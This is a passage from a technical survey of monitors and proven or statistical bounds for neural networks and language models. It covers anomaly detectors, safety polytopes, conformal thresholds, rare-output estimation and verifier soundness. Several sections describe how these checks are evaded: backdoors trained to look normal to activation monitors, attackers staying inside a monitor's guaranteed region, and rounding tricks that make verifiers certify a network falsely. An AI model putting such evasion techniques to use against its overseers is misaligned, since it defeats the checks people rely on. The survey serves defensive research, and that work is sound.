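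In the two-neuron example, suppose one normal input is x = (0.5, 0.2) and Δ is 0.1. The input of the first ReLU, y₁ = x₁ + x₂, is 0.7 at x, but it can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9 for inputs within Δ of x. The robust monitor accepts this whole interval, whereas a monitor that stored only 0.7 would raise an alarm at 0.8.

Cheng proves that the robust monitor never raises an alarm for an input within Δ of a training example. The proof requires only sound bounds. The runtime check remains the same simple comparison. In the race-track test, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detection rate for conditions missing from the training data, such as darkness, a construction site or ice on the track, stayed roughly the same.

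That detection rate is an empirical result that the proof does not support. A monitor with infinitely wide limits would satisfy the same theorem and never raise an alarm. Cheng reports that some monitors with no false alarms in the test raised very few warnings of any kind. The guarantee also means that if an attacker fools the network by changing a training image by less than Δ, the monitor will not raise an alarm.

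Loose bounds make these limits too wide, which causes misses rather than false alarms. For example, suppose a later neuron adds the two ReLU outputs. For inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.2), both ReLUs are on and the sum is 2x₁, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic, which Cheng used, gives 0.6 to 1.4, so the monitor would accept a value of 1.3 that none of these inputs can produce. CROWN would give the exact range because both ReLUs stay on for all these inputs.

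Better bounds could therefore make such a monitor more sensitive without slowing it down, because the operator computes them before deployment, once per normal example, and can spend minutes on each. Cheng's method also allows the changes to start at a later layer, so in a deep model the bounds need to pass through only one or two blocks. The guarantee then covers inputs whose activations at that layer are close to those of a normal example, so it may not cover a reworded prompt.

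Bounds can also prove that the monitor will detect an anomaly, but only if someone can describe the anomaly as conditions on the inputs. Suppose the stored limit for y₁ is 0.9 and the anomalies are all inputs with x₁ and x₂ both at least 0.6. Then y₁ is at least 1.2 for every anomaly, so the monitor catches them all. There is no such description for ice on a track or a new kind of harmful request.

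### A fault detector with a proven false-alarm rate

Cheng's proof covers inputs close to the training examples, but it does not say how often normal inputs will fall outside that region. A stronger guarantee is possible when the operator knows how the normal variation arises. Hashemi, Fazlyab and Ruths (2021), in *Performance Bounds for Neural Network Estimators*, monitor a physical system whose sensors have random noise of a known distribution. A neural network predicts the next measurement from the current one and the N before it. The detector works as follows:

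1. It draws an ellipsoid around each of the N + 1 measurements. The size of the ellipsoid is such that the noise stays inside it with probability p.
2. A semidefinite program computes a larger ellipsoid that contains every prediction the network could make if the true values lay anywhere in those ellipsoids.
3. The detector widens this region by one more noise ellipsoid, to allow for noise in the next measurement.
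4. If the next measurement falls outside the widened region, the detector raises an alarm.

A false alarm is possible only if at least one of N + 2 noise values falls outside its ellipsoid. If the noise values are independent, all of them stay inside with probability p^(N+2), so the false-alarm rate is at most

1 − p^(N+2).

With p = 0.99 and N = 3, this is about 4.9%. The argument also assumes that the network's error in predicting the noise-free system is negligible, although an operator who can bound that error could enlarge the region to account for it.

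Hashemi and colleagues tested the detector in two simulations with p = 0.95, using networks with 12 and 25 hidden neurons.

| System | Proven limit on false alarms | Measured false alarms | Alarm rate during a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider on a rotating beam, N = 1 | 14.26% | 0.7% | 27.17% (vibration), 25.35% (shifted sensor) |
| Two connected water tanks, N = 3 | 22.62% | 0% | 58.1% (partly blocked drain) |

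The measured rates are far below the limits. Much of the difference arises because a noise value outside its ellipsoid usually does not push the measurement outside the final region. An operator who needs a proven rate of 1% with N = 3 has to raise p to about 0.998. With two sensor readings per step, as in both simulations, this makes the noise ellipsoids about 44% wider than at p = 0.95, so the detector will miss more faults. The alarm rates during faults are also measured and have no proven minimum.

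The proof combines a worst-case bound on the network with a probability for the noise. Engineers can often measure the distribution of sensor noise in advance. There is no comparable statistical model of how normal prompts vary, so a guarantee for a language model would have to be based on samples of its traffic.

### Thousands of activations

Range monitors also become harder to use as the number of activations grows. Suppose a monitor checks 4,096 activations, and each independently leaves its range on 0.1% of normal inputs. The chance that all of them stay in range is 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁶, or about 1.7%, so the monitor raises an alarm on about 98% of normal inputs. To keep false alarms to 1% of normal inputs, each activation may leave its range on only about 0.00025% of them, or about one in 400,000.

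Real activations depend on one another, which can lower the total alarm rate. If all 4,096 left their ranges on the same inputs, the total would be 0.1%. The total can never exceed the sum of the individual rates, so a rate of 0.00025% per activation keeps it at about 1% or less, however the activations depend on one another.

Setting limits that normal inputs rarely cross requires a lot of data. If the monitor stores the lowest and highest values of each activation over n normal inputs, a new normal input falls outside a given activation's range with probability 2/(n + 1), because the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values. With 60,000 normal inputs and 4,096 independent activations, about 13% of new normal inputs would raise an alarm. Lowering this to 1% would take about 800,000 normal inputs.

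Wide ranges also miss anomalies that spread thinly over many activations. If each of 4,096 activations follows a bell curve, limits with a total false-alarm rate of 1% lie about 4.7 standard deviations from the mean. An anomaly that shifts every activation by one standard deviation would cross at least one limit only about a third of the time. But it would double the sum of the squared deviations from about 4,096 to about 8,192, and that sum normally varies by only about 90. A monitor that tracks the sum would catch the anomaly almost every time.

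Monitoring fewer features reduces false alarms. If ten independent features each leave their range on 0.1% of normal inputs, the monitor raises a false alarm on about 1% of those inputs. Cheng and colleagues monitored only a quarter of the neurons for stop signs. But a monitor cannot detect an anomaly that affects only the activations it ignores.

Clustering the examples makes the boxes tighter, so they catch more anomalies, but it also makes false alarms more common because each box is built from fewer examples. Dividing the 60,000 examples into ten equal, well-separated clusters would make each activation ten times as likely to leave its range, raising the false-alarm rate from 13% to about 75%.

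### Half-spaces learned from labelled examples

A box in 4,096 dimensions has 8,192 flat sides, two for each activation. A monitor may need far fewer sides if each can combine many activations. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn a shape of this kind, which they call a safety polytope. A small layer turns the language model's activations h into features z by multiplying them by a matrix, adding constants and applying a ReLU. The model's state counts as safe if

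φ_k·z ≤ ξ_k for every k from 1 to K,

where training determines the directions φ_k and the limits ξ_k. Each inequality allows one half of the feature space, hence the name half-space. Training penalizes a safe example that comes too close to any limit and an unsafe example that does not clearly exceed at least one. The language model itself does not change.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, two of which have 4,096 activations per token at the monitored layer. Between 20 and 30 half-spaces were enough, and adding more helped little. With 30 half-spaces and a total false-alarm rate of 1%, each half-space can have a false-alarm rate of about 0.033%, over a hundred times the rate allowed for each activation in the box. Many half-spaces were rarely active during training, and *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*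 (2026) describes adding a training term that encourages more balanced use.

The polytope labelled fewer test examples correctly than an ordinary neural classifier with the same number of parameters. It scored 91.2% against the classifier's 97.3% on Llama 2 7B, 90.8% against 92.9% on Ministral 8B, and 84.0% against 87.6% on Qwen2 1.5B. The polytope did better as a guide for changing the model's behaviour. When the activations left the polytope, the program moved them back towards the safe region before the model chose the next token. This lowered the average success rate of nine kinds of attack from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral and from 27.6% to 11.8% on Qwen2, and scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. However, the altered models, particularly Ministral, could produce incoherent text under many attacks.

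Unlike range monitors, the method needs unsafe examples to learn its half-spaces, and it may miss a kind of harm that resembles none of them. Chen and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and note that existing theorems about learning polytopes from data depend on assumptions that are hard to check in practice.

A dual bound could supply a limited proof. Each φ_k·z is a weighted sum of ReLUs, like f in the two-neuron example, so one backward pass per half-space gives an upper bound on it over all activations within a distance ε of the current ones. If every bound stays below its limit, no change to this layer's activations no larger than ε can turn the "safe" verdict into "unsafe". The proof would not show whether the half-spaces correctly separate harmful text from harmless text, and the polytope's error rate of 9% to 16% comes from mistakes in that separation.

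### Anomaly detection in language models

Other researchers have looked for unusual activations in language models without using fixed ranges. Their approach, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is meant to flag outputs that the model produces by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look acceptable.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one list and to use a faulty shortcut when it contains a name from another. They trained anomaly detectors only on easy questions with names of the first kind, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher score than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect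 separation.

One of their detectors closely resembles a range monitor. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a short list of active features, and counts the features that never appeared on normal data. Its average AUROC on Llama was 0.737. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far activations are from their normal average relative to their usual variation, scored 0.741. The two detectors succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.99, so the choice between them made little difference.

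Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On addition, the count of new features reached 0.998 on Llama. On questions about city populations, the average over all detectors on Llama was 0.494 and the best reached only 0.581, although Llama had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of name. The average for Mistral on the same questions was 0.909. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks.

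Even the average AUROCs would be too low for a practical alarm. If normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.737 would catch only about 8% of anomalies at a 1% false-alarm rate.

A proven limit would do little to change that. Widening the range of normal activations, as Cheng does, prevents some false alarms but can only reduce the number of anomalies that cross the limit. The limit is at least easy to compute for the Mahalanobis distance, which is √((h − m)ᵀA(h − m)), where m is the normal average and A is the inverse of the covariance matrix. If noise moves the activations by at most ε, the distance changes by at most ε√λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A. As with a linear probe, the operator only has to shift the threshold. Raising it by this amount rules out alarms caused by the noise alone. On the population questions, no threshold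 works, even with a proof, because the scores of normal and anomalous inputs overlap almost completely.

An attacker may also train a model so that its anomalous activations look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore avoids comparing activations. Its method makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and records how each alteration changes the loss on the current output and on a set of trusted examples. The loss is high when the model assigns the output a low probability. If the model handles the input the same way as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together, so a low correlation indicates an anomaly.

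They tested the method on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The table gives the AUROC measured after the models had learned the backdoor well.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
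| User's biography indicates a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Training to hide the backdoor from activation monitors, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

Limits on activations can fail badly when the anomaly has no obvious mark, as with the biography and hidden backdoors. Functional attribution works on both, but it needs many forward passes and gradient calculations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check cases that a faster monitor has flagged. Their theoretical argument for why it works is that a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the trusted examples, so the backdoor's losses should vary separately from those of the trusted examples. This argument relies on approximations and does not guarantee that the method will catch a given backdoor.

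The alarm threshold is also empirical. One option Keenan and colleagues describe is to set it so that 5% of the trusted examples would raise an alarm. A worst-case bound on the correlation score would have to cover input changes for every altered copy of the model, and each copy would need its own bound through all the blocks. With 100 copies, that would take at least 100 times the computation of a single bound, which is already out of reach for a large model.

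## Bounds on probability in place of worst-case bounds

A worst-case bound must cover every member of the admissible set, however unlikely. In the two-neuron example the maximum is 2, so no valid upper bound can fall below a threshold of 1.9. But if every point in the box is equally likely, the output exceeds 1.9 only about 2.6% of the time. An operator who can accept a small, known failure rate therefore has more options than one who needs certainty.

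The probability can be over variations of the current request, over future requests, or over the answers the model might write. Several of the methods run entirely before deployment.

| Approach | Main assumption | Result | Work per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variations of a request | Scores follow a bell curve | Estimated share of variations that keep the answer | Hundreds of model runs |
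| Conformal prediction | New requests resemble past ones | Limit on the average false-alarm rate | One comparison |
| Trials without a failure | Trials are independent and match deployment | Limit on the failure rate, with 95% confidence | None |
| Rare-output estimation | The search or fitted curve captures the rare cases | Estimated failure rate | None |
| Compact proof | A stated distribution of inputs | Proven minimum for average accuracy | None |
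| Heuristic estimator | Parts are independent unless an argument links them | Best guess | None |
| Search through likely answers | Known token probabilities and a fixed checker | Proven range for one prompt's risk | About two minutes |

### Random variations of a request

In *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2026) adapt RoMA, a statistical method designed for image classifiers, into a runtime monitor for language models. The monitor creates random variations of a request and records the model's confidence in a given answer for each one. It then tests whether these scores follow a bell curve and, if they do not, tries a Box–Cox transformation, which rescales them with a power function to bring them closer to that shape. The fitted curve gives the probability that the confidence stays above a limit such as 0.5. The monitor needs only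 the scores, so it also works on a model whose weights are secret.

Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, a formal method that computes the exact share of inputs that violate a specification. On the six small networks where Exact Count finished within 24 hours, the two methods' results differed by at most one percentage point. RoMA took 444 to 487 seconds per network. Exact Count took 211 to 3,696 seconds and was faster on two of the six. On another small network and five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Exact Count did not finish within 24 hours, while RoMA took 8 to 15 minutes. The best verifiers in the 2026 competition can determine within two minutes whether such a network has any violation, but they do not measure how common violations are.

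None of these networks is a language model. Levy and colleagues also tested RoMA on two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. RoMA processed 1,821 sentences in under 36 minutes, or about 1.2 seconds each, and estimated that about 97% of small changes to the numbers representing a sentence would leave the answer correct. The scores followed a bell curve for 82% of the sentences with one version and 75% with the other.

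In a test on typing errors, the scores did not follow a bell curve even after the transformation. Sampling still gave an estimate of 94.4%, close to the 94.6% found by trying every single-character replacement. But the test used 500 variations per sentence, and running a large model 500 times for each request would far exceed the monitoring overheads that companies have published.

Assuming a bell curve matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.06. The limit of 0.5 is five standard deviations below the average, so the fitted curve puts the failure rate at about one in 3.5 million. But suppose one variation in 1,000 contains a trigger that sends the score to zero. A sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such variation. The fit would then look perfect, but the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 3,500. Agreement to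 within one percentage point on failure rates between 10% and 95% is no evidence against this kind of error.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction limits how often a monitor raises an alarm on normal requests, whatever the distribution of the scores. The operator scores n normal requests and sorts the scores. If a new normal request comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 possible ranks. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, the operator sets the threshold at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 999 requests and α = 1%, this is the 990th lowest score, and a new normal request exceeds it with probability at most 10 in 1,000. The only assumption is exchangeability, which means that every order of the n + 1 requests is equally likely.

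Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a related technique, risk control, to monitor answers as a model writes them. A separate model scores the text so far, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* describes how they chose the threshold. They measured how often each candidate wrongly stopped a safe output, added a small margin because the rate may be higher on new data, and kept the strictest threshold whose adjusted rate was below the user's limit. They counted whole outputs, so the limit applies to a complete answer rather than to each check, which avoids the build-up of false alarms that Gao calculated. Schirmer and colleagues report that the monitor is competitive with more advanced ones based on sequential hypothesis tests.

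The guarantee is an average over all normal requests, so the false alarm rate can differ widely between groups. If 5% of normal requests are medical and all the false alarms fall on them, an overall rate of 1% means the monitor blocks one normal medical request in five. The guarantee also does not limit misses. An operator can limit the share of misses by calibrating on harmful examples instead, but only for future harmful requests that resemble those examples.

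When deployment data shift, exchangeability fails. If a harmless kind of request that was absent from the calibration data grows to 10% of traffic and always scores above the threshold, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 10.9%. In general, the rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new traffic, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. The operator rarely knows this distance. Regular recalibration helps with slow changes, but an attacker can choose a request after studying the monitor, and no calibration sample represents such choices. A dual bound holds for every request in its admissible set, including one that an attacker has chosen.

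### What n trials without a failure can prove

The same limits of sampling apply to the failure rate itself. If a system fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is

p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure in that many trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

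The operator can run these trials before deployment, so the bound needs no work per request. But the trials must come from the same distribution as real traffic, and someone must recognize every failure. Three million trials is also a small number compared with the traffic of a popular service. At 100 million requests a day, a failure rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

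Wu and Hilton (2024) look for ways around this limit in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They note that when the true probability of failure is far below 1/n, n samples almost always contain no failures, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the output appears only when three particular words occur together, each with probability 1/100, so the output has a probability of one in a million. If the program instead draws each word with probability 1/2, the output appears in one sample in eight. Each such sample is given a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or eight in a million, so the average is again one in a million. This works only if the program finds the words. If another trigger also produces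 the output and the program misses it, the estimate is too low.

The other approach fits a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolates. One such method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so the 65,536 samples in the tests give about 4.3 billion combinations. The method treats the two parts as independent. If the output requires an unusual value of each part, and each value occurs once in 1,000 inputs, the method estimates a rate of one in a million, but the true rate is one in 1,000 if the two values always occur together.

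Wu and Hilton tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. In each test, they estimated how often random text from one of eight simple distributions would make a given token the model's top choice. To find the true rates, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion samples. Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates, which an operator would not know.

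*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the tests without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate the probability. The paper's own method breaks the rare event into a series of likelier steps. It starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and randomly changes them, and repeats with a stricter cutoff. If it keeps half in each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

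This method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better on the one- and four-layer models and performed roughly as well on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it usually overestimated. Overestimates are safer for an alarm limit, but neither method's estimate is a bound. Parulekar and Liu traced some of their own method's severe underestimates to a poor fit between its assumed distribution and the real activations.

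All these tests concern single tokens, although harmful behaviour usually involves many. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) that estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to one fixed request. The method steers the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then corrects for the steering as in importance sampling. This is closer to what a monitor needs, but the result is still an estimate.

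### Compact proofs of average performance

One can also prove a bound on an average without running every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this using an explanation of how the model works. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one attention head and no feed-forward layers, and on average they were right on 99.92% of inputs.

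The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. Because the head's output is a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. The program then has to consider fewer than 64³ (about 262,000) combinations of numbers instead of all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs.

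Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and assume the worst possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, a proof can assume that the last number in the sequence has its most harmful possible effect, without checking which other numbers accompany it. If the model could be wrong on an input under these assumptions, the proof counts that input as an error.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions |
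|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion | 1 billion |
| Check the simpler sequences | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
| Also take worst cases for separate parts | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| The same, without separating out averages | 34.9% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

The number of unexplained dimensions is how many free values are still needed to describe the model's behaviour, assuming the explanation is right. The first use of the explanation reduced the computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. Reducing the computation by a further factor of 16 lowered the proven accuracy by 25 points. Proofs of the same length gave better bounds on models that fitted the explanation more closely.

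The row about averages shows how close this is to a dual bound. Suppose a model's safety margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the proof has to minimize the two parts separately to save time. The result can be poor because each part may choose a different y. For any function λ,

min(f + g) ≥ min[f(x, y) + λ(y)] + min[g(y, z) − λ(y)].

Here λ acts as a multiplier, and Gross and colleagues set it to the average of g over z. For example, let f = −y and g = y + z, with y between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. The true minimum of f + g is −0.1. With λ = 0 the bound is −10.1, and with λ(y) = y it is exact. A verifier would search for λ by optimization, but Gross and colleagues choose it from the knowledge that g depends mainly on y.

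A single violation in the admissible set rules out a proof by dual bound, whereas a compact proof bounds the average over a whole distribution, so a few failing inputs weaken it only slightly. An operator would compute the compact proof once per model and could not use it to clear an individual request. A proven accuracy of 95% also allows failures in up to one case in 20, which is far too many for the risks that concern operators most.

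Worst-case assumptions build up here as they do in bound propagation. Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the weight matrices that determine the attention scores and assumed the worst possible combination of errors. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, so the proof was not useful. In practice, errors partly cancel. One hundred unrelated errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it includes an argument that they are unrelated. Gross and colleagues suspect that such cancellation often has no short explanation, and they suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case ones.

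### Heuristic estimators

The Alignment Research Center, which also funded the work on compact proofs, studies how to make such typical-case reasoning precise. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess at the expression's value. The algorithm treats parts of the expression as independent unless an argument connects them.

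In one example, the expression is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, each digit averages 4.5, so the guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the guess to 90.5. With proofs for all 20 digits, the guess becomes the exact value, 78.

If an argument proves that a quantity lies between two limits, a heuristic estimator given that argument should return an estimate between them. A dual bound could therefore serve as one of its arguments. The estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors, since it could otherwise correct them in advance. But Christiano and colleagues show that a version of this requirement is hard to meet even for a simple problem, estimating the average product of several correlated normal variables, where computing a suitable linear estimate is #P-hard (at least as hard as any problem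 in NP). They do not yet have a general estimator with all the properties they want.

Working estimators exist for a narrow class of networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of layered networks with random weights and random inputs. Like bound propagation, their method passes a description of the activations from layer to layer, but it tracks means, variances and finer statistics called cumulants instead of ranges.

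In the two-neuron example, if x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, y₁ and y₂ each have mean 0 and variance 2/3. If we treat y₁ and y₂ as normally distributed, each ReLU's average output is √(2/3)/√(2π), or about 0.326, which gives an average of 0.65 for f. The true average is 0.667. The approximation is good but gives no guarantee. For example, it assigns a 0.7% probability to y₁ exceeding 2, which is impossible.

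On random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the program beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events, where sampling is weakest. However, random weights make a network's statistics unusually regular. A trained model may contain a circuit deliberately built to respond to one rare phrase, and an estimator would need an argument that describes that circuit. No one knows yet whether such arguments can be produced for a large language model.

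### Proven bounds on the probability of a bad answer

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes proven upper and lower bounds on the probability that a full-size language model's answer to a single prompt satisfies a rule. A fixed program, such as a toxicity classifier or a search for insecure code, determines whether a complete answer satisfies the rule.

A forward pass gives the exact probability of every possible next token, and multiplying these along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. The program builds a tree of partial answers and always extends the most likely one that is still unresolved. At any point,

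- the lower bound is the total probability of complete answers that satisfy the rule;
- the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of answers that violate it.

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.7, begins with "Sure" with probability 0.2, and begins some other way with probability 0.1. If the refusal satisfies the rule, the bounds on the probability of satisfying the rule are 0.7 and 1. If the program then finds that 60% of the answers beginning with "Sure" violate the rule, the upper bound falls to 0.88. An operator who requires a probability of at least 0.9 can already reject the prompt, although the program has not resolved the remaining 18% of the probability.

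This method is branch and bound over answers, so the program can stop at any time, and the gap between the bounds equals the unresolved probability. It does not relax the network, so the network's depth and activation functions do not loosen the bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one partial answer per forward pass can resolve all answers above a given probability in fewer passes than this one. The method also solves the problem of monitoring text not yet written, because it weights each possible ending by its probability instead of treating all endings alike.

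The tests covered five models, with 300 prompts per task. The prompts combined difficult requests with instructions designed to break the models' safeguards, and answers were limited to 32 tokens. A prompt is "risky" if its upper bound is below 0.9, "safe" if its lower bound is at least 0.9, and "open" otherwise.

| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Average bounds on the non-toxic share |
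|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 68%–91% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 3%–32% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 0.4%–39% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 57%–79% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 2%–24% |

Parameter count has little effect on how many prompts remain undecided, but it strongly affects bounds propagated through the network. However, a "safe" verdict is weak because it allows violations in up to 10% of answers. To prove a limit of one in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability.

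Checking a prompt took about two minutes, but Wadhwa and colleagues checked 300 prompts in under 25 minutes by running 32 at once. On toxicity, four of the five models averaged 447 to 595 forward passes per prompt, whereas writing a 32-token answer takes 32. If an operator checked only the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates, at 500 passes per prompt, the compute for 32-token answers would rise by about 86%.

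Longer answers are a more serious obstacle. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 0.9, the most likely 32-token answer has a probability of 3.4%, but the most likely 500-token answer has one of about 10⁻²³. Proving that long answers are safe would then take too many passes to be feasible. Proving danger can be easier, because once a partial answer contains a violation that no later text can undo, the program can count the probability of all its continuations at once.

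A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled such chains and bounded only the short answers that followed. On the coding task, they selected chains whose draft code satisfied the rule. The answer was still provably risky for 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in another, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

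The proofs apply to one prompt at a time and to sampling directly from the model's probabilities. To estimate the share of risky prompts in a whole population, Wadhwa and colleagues drew 300 prompts at random and computed a confidence interval. For prompts that try to extract private email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% are risky for every model. The limits of sampling apply again here, because even if none of the 300 prompts had been risky, the 3/n rule would only have shown that the risky share was below about 1%.

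## What a local certificate leaves unproved about safety

Suppose a bound falls below its limit and the verifier has no bug. In the image tests by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, this means that m(x) ≥ 0 for every image x in a small box, where m is the correct digit's score minus a rival's. That is a statement about arithmetic. To conclude that a deployed language model behaves safely, an operator needs four more things to be true:

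- the program that runs computes the same function as the network in the proof;
- the admissible set contains the inputs that matter;
- outputs that meet the specification are harmless;
- the guarantee extends to a whole answer or a whole series of actions.

### The network in the proof and the network that runs

Most verifiers prove facts about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision with rounding downwards. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, because double precision cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it down to 2⁵³. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

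An attacker can use such a sum as a hidden switch. In exact arithmetic it always equals 1, so the verifier checks only the network's normal behaviour. On a machine that adds in another order it equals 0, and the network can swap its classes. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of operations in this way, and every verifier they tested gave false guarantees about them. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because its guarantee would still apply to the exact-arithmetic network rather than the deployed one. Ataei's correction for inexact solvers has the same limitation, since it accounts for rounding in the bound but not in the network. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found inputs for which rounding breaks a verifier's guarantees.

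Language models change their answers even without an attacker. Different generations of graphics processors multiply matrices with different routines, which add numbers in different orders and so round the results slightly differently. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), such small differences can change the next token when the top candidates are close. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens, even though they always chose the most likely token. The order of additions can also depend on which other users' requests the server processes in the same batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

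One remedy is a margin at every layer, which the verifier could set to cover the largest possible rounding error. Adding n numbers in any order causes an error of at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of one rounding. For 4,096 numbers in 32-bit precision, this is about 0.02% of that sum. In the example with 2⁵³, the margin would be larger than 1, so the monitor would leave the case undecided instead of wrongly clearing it. But later layers can amplify the margins, and the fast matrix units on current chips round in undocumented ways.

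Another remedy is to fix the order of the arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues wrote routines in which the order of additions depends only on the shapes of the matrices. In seven test cases, the results were bit-for-bit identical on three generations of processor. Their system also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the leading earlier method, which uses higher precision to make disagreements rare. The routines cover the matrix multiplications in the linear layers but not attention or normalization. Fixing the arithmetic there as well would give the verifier a single function to bound.

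Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, changes the network. A proof about the original weights does not apply to the quantized network unless the verifier also bounds the effect of rounding. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as a way to make guarantees hold for the deployed program.

Even the prompt may differ from the one in the proof, and an admissible set built around the earlier prompt may not contain the new one. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone raised the share of prompts with diverging answers by up to 37.6 percentage points.

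### Covering text

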